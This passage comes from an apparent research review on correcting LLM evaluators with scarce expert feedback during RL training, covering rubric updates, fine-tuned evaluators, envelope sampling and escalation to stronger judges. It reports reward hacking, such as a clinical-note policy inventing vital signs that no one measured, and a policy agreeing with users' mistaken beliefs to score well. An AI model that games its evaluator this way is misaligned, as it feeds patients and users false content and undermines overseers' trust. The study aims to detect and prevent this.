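4. The expert scores about 100 new answers. If the average has not fallen by more than one standard deviation, training continues from step 3. If it has, the process returns to step 1.

The second version fine-tunes the evaluator to reproduce the expert's written critiques and scores. These evaluators stayed more reliable, so Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

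To measure how much gain was possible, they also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain each method recovered and how many times fewer expert judgements it used.

| Method | Stories: gain recovered | Stories: saving | Plans: gain recovered | Plans: saving |
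|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected evaluator | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Rubrics updated from feedback | up to 35% | 50 times | about 35% | 30 times |
| Fine-tuning, fewer judgements | about 80% | up to 20 times | – | – |
| Fine-tuning, full recovery | 100% | 3 times | 100% | 10 times |

Training with the uncorrected evaluator improved stories by about 3 points and plans by about 7. Even those gains depended on some expert judgements, because Ye and Benton used the expert to decide when to stop training. Without that check, a developer would probably have trained past the peak.

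For plans, rewriting the rubric did no better than leaving the evaluator uncorrected. The difference between 35% and 39% probably means little, since each method had only one or two runs. Haiku 4.5 was already a much better grader of plans than Qwen3-8B was of stories, so instructions may have had less room to improve it.

### Why new instructions stopped helping

The rubric runs improved almost entirely in the first round. In one story run, four rounds of new rubrics used about 3,000 expert judgements, but the expert's scores barely rose after the first correction. Most of those judgements were used to check for overoptimization and choose between rubrics, since a single rubric needs only ten graded answers.

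By the second round, the policy's answers already scored near the top of the evaluator's scale, and they still did under the new rubric, so the scores barely distinguished good answers from bad ones. The evaluator also agreed with the expert less under the new prompts than under the first ones, even though the new prompts came from feedback on the policy's latest answers. Ye and Benton conclude that the evaluator's judgement becomes harder to adjust by prompting once a policy has trained against it. A likely reason is that instructing an evaluator to look for clichés doesn't enable it to recognise new ones.

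Putting examples of the expert's grading into the prompt generally worked no better. Examples specific to each story topic recovered about 35% of the gain but required about 5,000 judgements, and the same approach did not help with plans.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, needs a lot of feedback before it helps. Fine-tuning on only a few graded stories made the evaluator agree with the expert less than before. The smallest successful story runs started with 3,000 judgements and added 1,500 per round.

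Later rounds of feedback improved the fine-tuned evaluators. Ye and Benton used the evaluators from three successive rounds to each train a story policy from scratch. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained policy's stories, but only the second and third recovered the full gain. The first had been trained on feedback about only those early stories. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar case, in which a fixed evaluator of reasoning steps became less accurate as training went on.

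Measuring how well the evaluator agrees with the expert does not replace checking the policy itself. Ye and Benton tried to use this agreement to predict each change in the expert's score, but they nearly always predicted an increase, even while the expert's scores were falling. They suspect that the policy fails suddenly, for example by giving rambling or incoherent answers, which would also make the fall steeper than Gao and colleagues' smooth curve.

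### Reasons and bare scores

Ye and Benton also trained a story evaluator on the expert's scores alone, using as many judgements as the version that recovered the full gain. Each update made its scores agree with the expert's again, but the policy overoptimized against it within 200 steps every time.

In the reverse experiment, an evaluator learned only from the written critiques, without the scores. It did as well as one that had both, and each recovered about 80% of the gain. An expert who finds it hard to say whether a story deserves 61 or 67 could apparently write a critique without giving a score.

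A critique can identify what is wrong with a story, such as its ending or dialogue, but a score of 40 can't. With only scores, the evaluator has to infer the fault from whatever the low-scoring stories have in common, which might be their length, and that inference fails once the policy starts writing differently. This is a plausible explanation for the advantage of critiques, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The scores-only evaluator produced a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first, so some of the advantage may come from that reasoning.

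### What a model in the expert's place leaves untested

Claude Opus both supplied the expert feedback and measured the result, so the experiments show that a policy can learn to score well with Claude Opus using fewer of its judgements. They don't show that people would prefer the stories or that the planned experiments would work. Even when the policy trained on the expert's scores, long runs ended in mode collapse, where its answers become nearly alike, and Ye and Benton had to stop the runs early by hand.

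A model is also a more convenient expert than a person. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points, but they all came from one grader. Human experts often disagree, as physicians did on more than a fifth of the HealthBench cases. An evaluator trained on several experts' critiques would have to reconcile their differences. In the plans task, the expert and the evaluator came from the same company, which may have made the expert's standards easier to learn.

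The smaller of the two fine-tuning runs for plans began with 3,000 written critiques. In the study by Goel and colleagues, which took its rubrics from published papers, experts spent 45 minutes on each comparison of plans. At that rate, 3,000 critiques would take 2,250 hours, ten times as long as all the human evaluation in that study. "Ten times fewer" is a real saving, but no group of human experts could have supplied the number it starts from.

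### Choosing what to label

A developer with a fixed amount of expert time can try to use it on the most informative answers. Asghari, Chute and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). Their reward model has several output layers that score the same answer separately. Disagreement between the layers indicates uncertainty, and a rater's choice is likely to improve the reward model more where uncertainty is high. The method uses this uncertainty to decide which two of the policy's answers to show the rater.

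With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched ordinary training on 200,000 choices collected in advance. Asghari and colleagues expect the saving to grow to a thousandfold at a million choices, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. The tenfold saving is also only partly due to the choice of pairs. The method also updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 prompts, and adds a small positive amount to every reinforcement signal, which kept the policy from collapsing. As in the other experiments, a large reward model replaced the human rater, and it also judged the final comparison.

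Ye and Benton picked answers that the evaluator graded inconsistently, or on which it disagreed most with the expert, but the resulting prompts were no better than those made from random answers. However, they were choosing five or ten examples for a prompt, and prompts had little effect after the first round, whereas Asghari and colleagues were choosing thousands of comparisons to train on.

In mathematics, a developer can choose which problems to label instead of which pairs of answers. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) sets a labelling budget and obtains the true answer for selected problems in each round of training. For the rest, it builds a substitute label from the policy's own answers, for example by taking the most common one. If the budget covers one problem in five, training on the other four depends on the policy's own answers being correct. True answers are therefore most useful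 for problems on which the policy keeps making the same mistake, because the substitute label would reinforce it. Wrong labels of that kind did lasting damage in Zhu and Kang's experiments.

An evaluator's worst errors may not appear in the current policy's answers. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that writes clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The evaluator rewarded complete notes, including ones with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody measured. Only 1.6% of the untrained model's notes contained three or more such inventions, so a random sample of eight notes has about a 12% chance of including such a note.

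Their solution, envelope sampling, chooses answers for experts to label by anticipating what training would produce. The developer first trains a trial policy on the uncorrected evaluator, then samples its answers, giving extra weight to the rarer ones, and has experts label the sample. The mathematical argument is that the loss from using the corrected evaluator depends on the product of two quantities. One is the error that remains on the kind of answers the experts labelled. The other is how much more often a trained policy could write some answer than that answer appeared in the labelling sample. Envelope sampling keeps the second quantity as small as possible in the worst case, assuming the uncorrected evaluator isn't too far from the truth.

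Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected the evaluator's rubric with eight labelled notes, chosen either from the untrained model's output or by envelope sampling. They then trained a policy on each version of the rubric.

| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
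| Trained after envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Eight labels prevented the damage, though they produced almost no gain in quality over the untrained model. GPT-5.6 stood in for physicians, so more labels could be needed with real physicians. A second experiment, with an evaluator that rewarded agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, gave a similar result. After 256 labels, the policy gave the wrong answer more than 33% of the time with ordinary sampling and 2.1% of the time with envelope sampling.

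### Passing uncertain cases upward

A weaker evaluator can also grade most answers and send the uncertain ones to a better judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues cite work by Zhenghao Xu and colleagues in which a reward model passes uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge. Those comparisons could instead go to a human expert.

Suppose a calibrated evaluator grades 1,000 answers, with 95% confidence in its verdicts on 800 of them and 50% confidence on the other 200. It should make about 40 mistakes in the first group and 100 in the second, so an expert who grades those 200 removes about 100 of the 140 mistakes. But if the evaluator is overconfident and only 85% of its verdicts in the first group are right, about 120 mistakes remain among the 800 answers the expert doesn't grade.

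Training makes this worse, because the policy gains most from mistakes that the evaluator makes confidently. The invented vital signs were errors of this kind. A developer who uses escalation should therefore also send the expert some answers that scored very well.

In GRPO, if a strict expert grades two answers in a group and a lenient evaluator grades the other six, the two lose reward just because they were doubtful enough to be escalated. Sending the whole group to the expert avoids this but uses more labels. Escalation can also distort measurement. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, warn that letting judges abstain when unsure can bias a comparison if they abstain more often on some models' answers than on others'.

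### How far a judge can stretch expert labels

Every check for overoptimization requires an estimate of the policy's true average quality, and a judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed. Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts grade a separate sample of 100 and approve 72, while the judge approves 82 of the same 100. The judge's approval rate is therefore about 10 points too high, and subtracting this from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 70%.

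Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much this kind of correction can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the true ones. However many answers the judge grades, each expert label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used without a judge. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are, and at least half the time, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. Each label then counts for at most two, which means the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

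The condition describes a weak judge. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a judge that approves everything is right 80% of the time but provides no information. A more useful judge with the same accuracy might recognise 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Its ρ² would be 0.26, and 100 expert labels combined with its judgements would be as informative as 136 expert labels alone. With a judge that was right 95% of the time on both kinds of answer, they would be as informative as 373.

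Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when strong models judged much weaker ones, apart from one case where the judge gave probabilities instead of verdicts and the reduction was slightly over half. They point out that the reduction can also exceed half when judging is much easier than answering, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each label can count for up to four.

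The theorem is about measurement and doesn't limit how much a policy can learn from a weak judge. To estimate an average, the developer has to know how much the judge overrates answers. In training, GRPO cancels any overrating that applies equally to a whole group of answers, and a policy can improve as long as its better answers tend to score higher. The theorem also doesn't conflict with Ye and Benton's tenfold saving, which came from teaching an evaluator with expert feedback and then using it to grade many new answers.

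The limit does apply to the pass-or-fail checks that a developer uses to decide when to stop training. With 100 expert labels and a true pass rate of 70%, the 95% interval is about 9 points either way. The best judge that the theorem allows would narrow it to about 6 points, which could still be too wide to detect the start of a decline. The developer also can't measure how much the judge overestimates the pass rate once and reuse the figure, because it may change as the policy learns which answers the judge scores highly. Early in training, the judge may be more accurate than the policy and save many labels. The saving shrinks as the policy's accuracy approaches the judge's, and by then overoptimization may already have begun.
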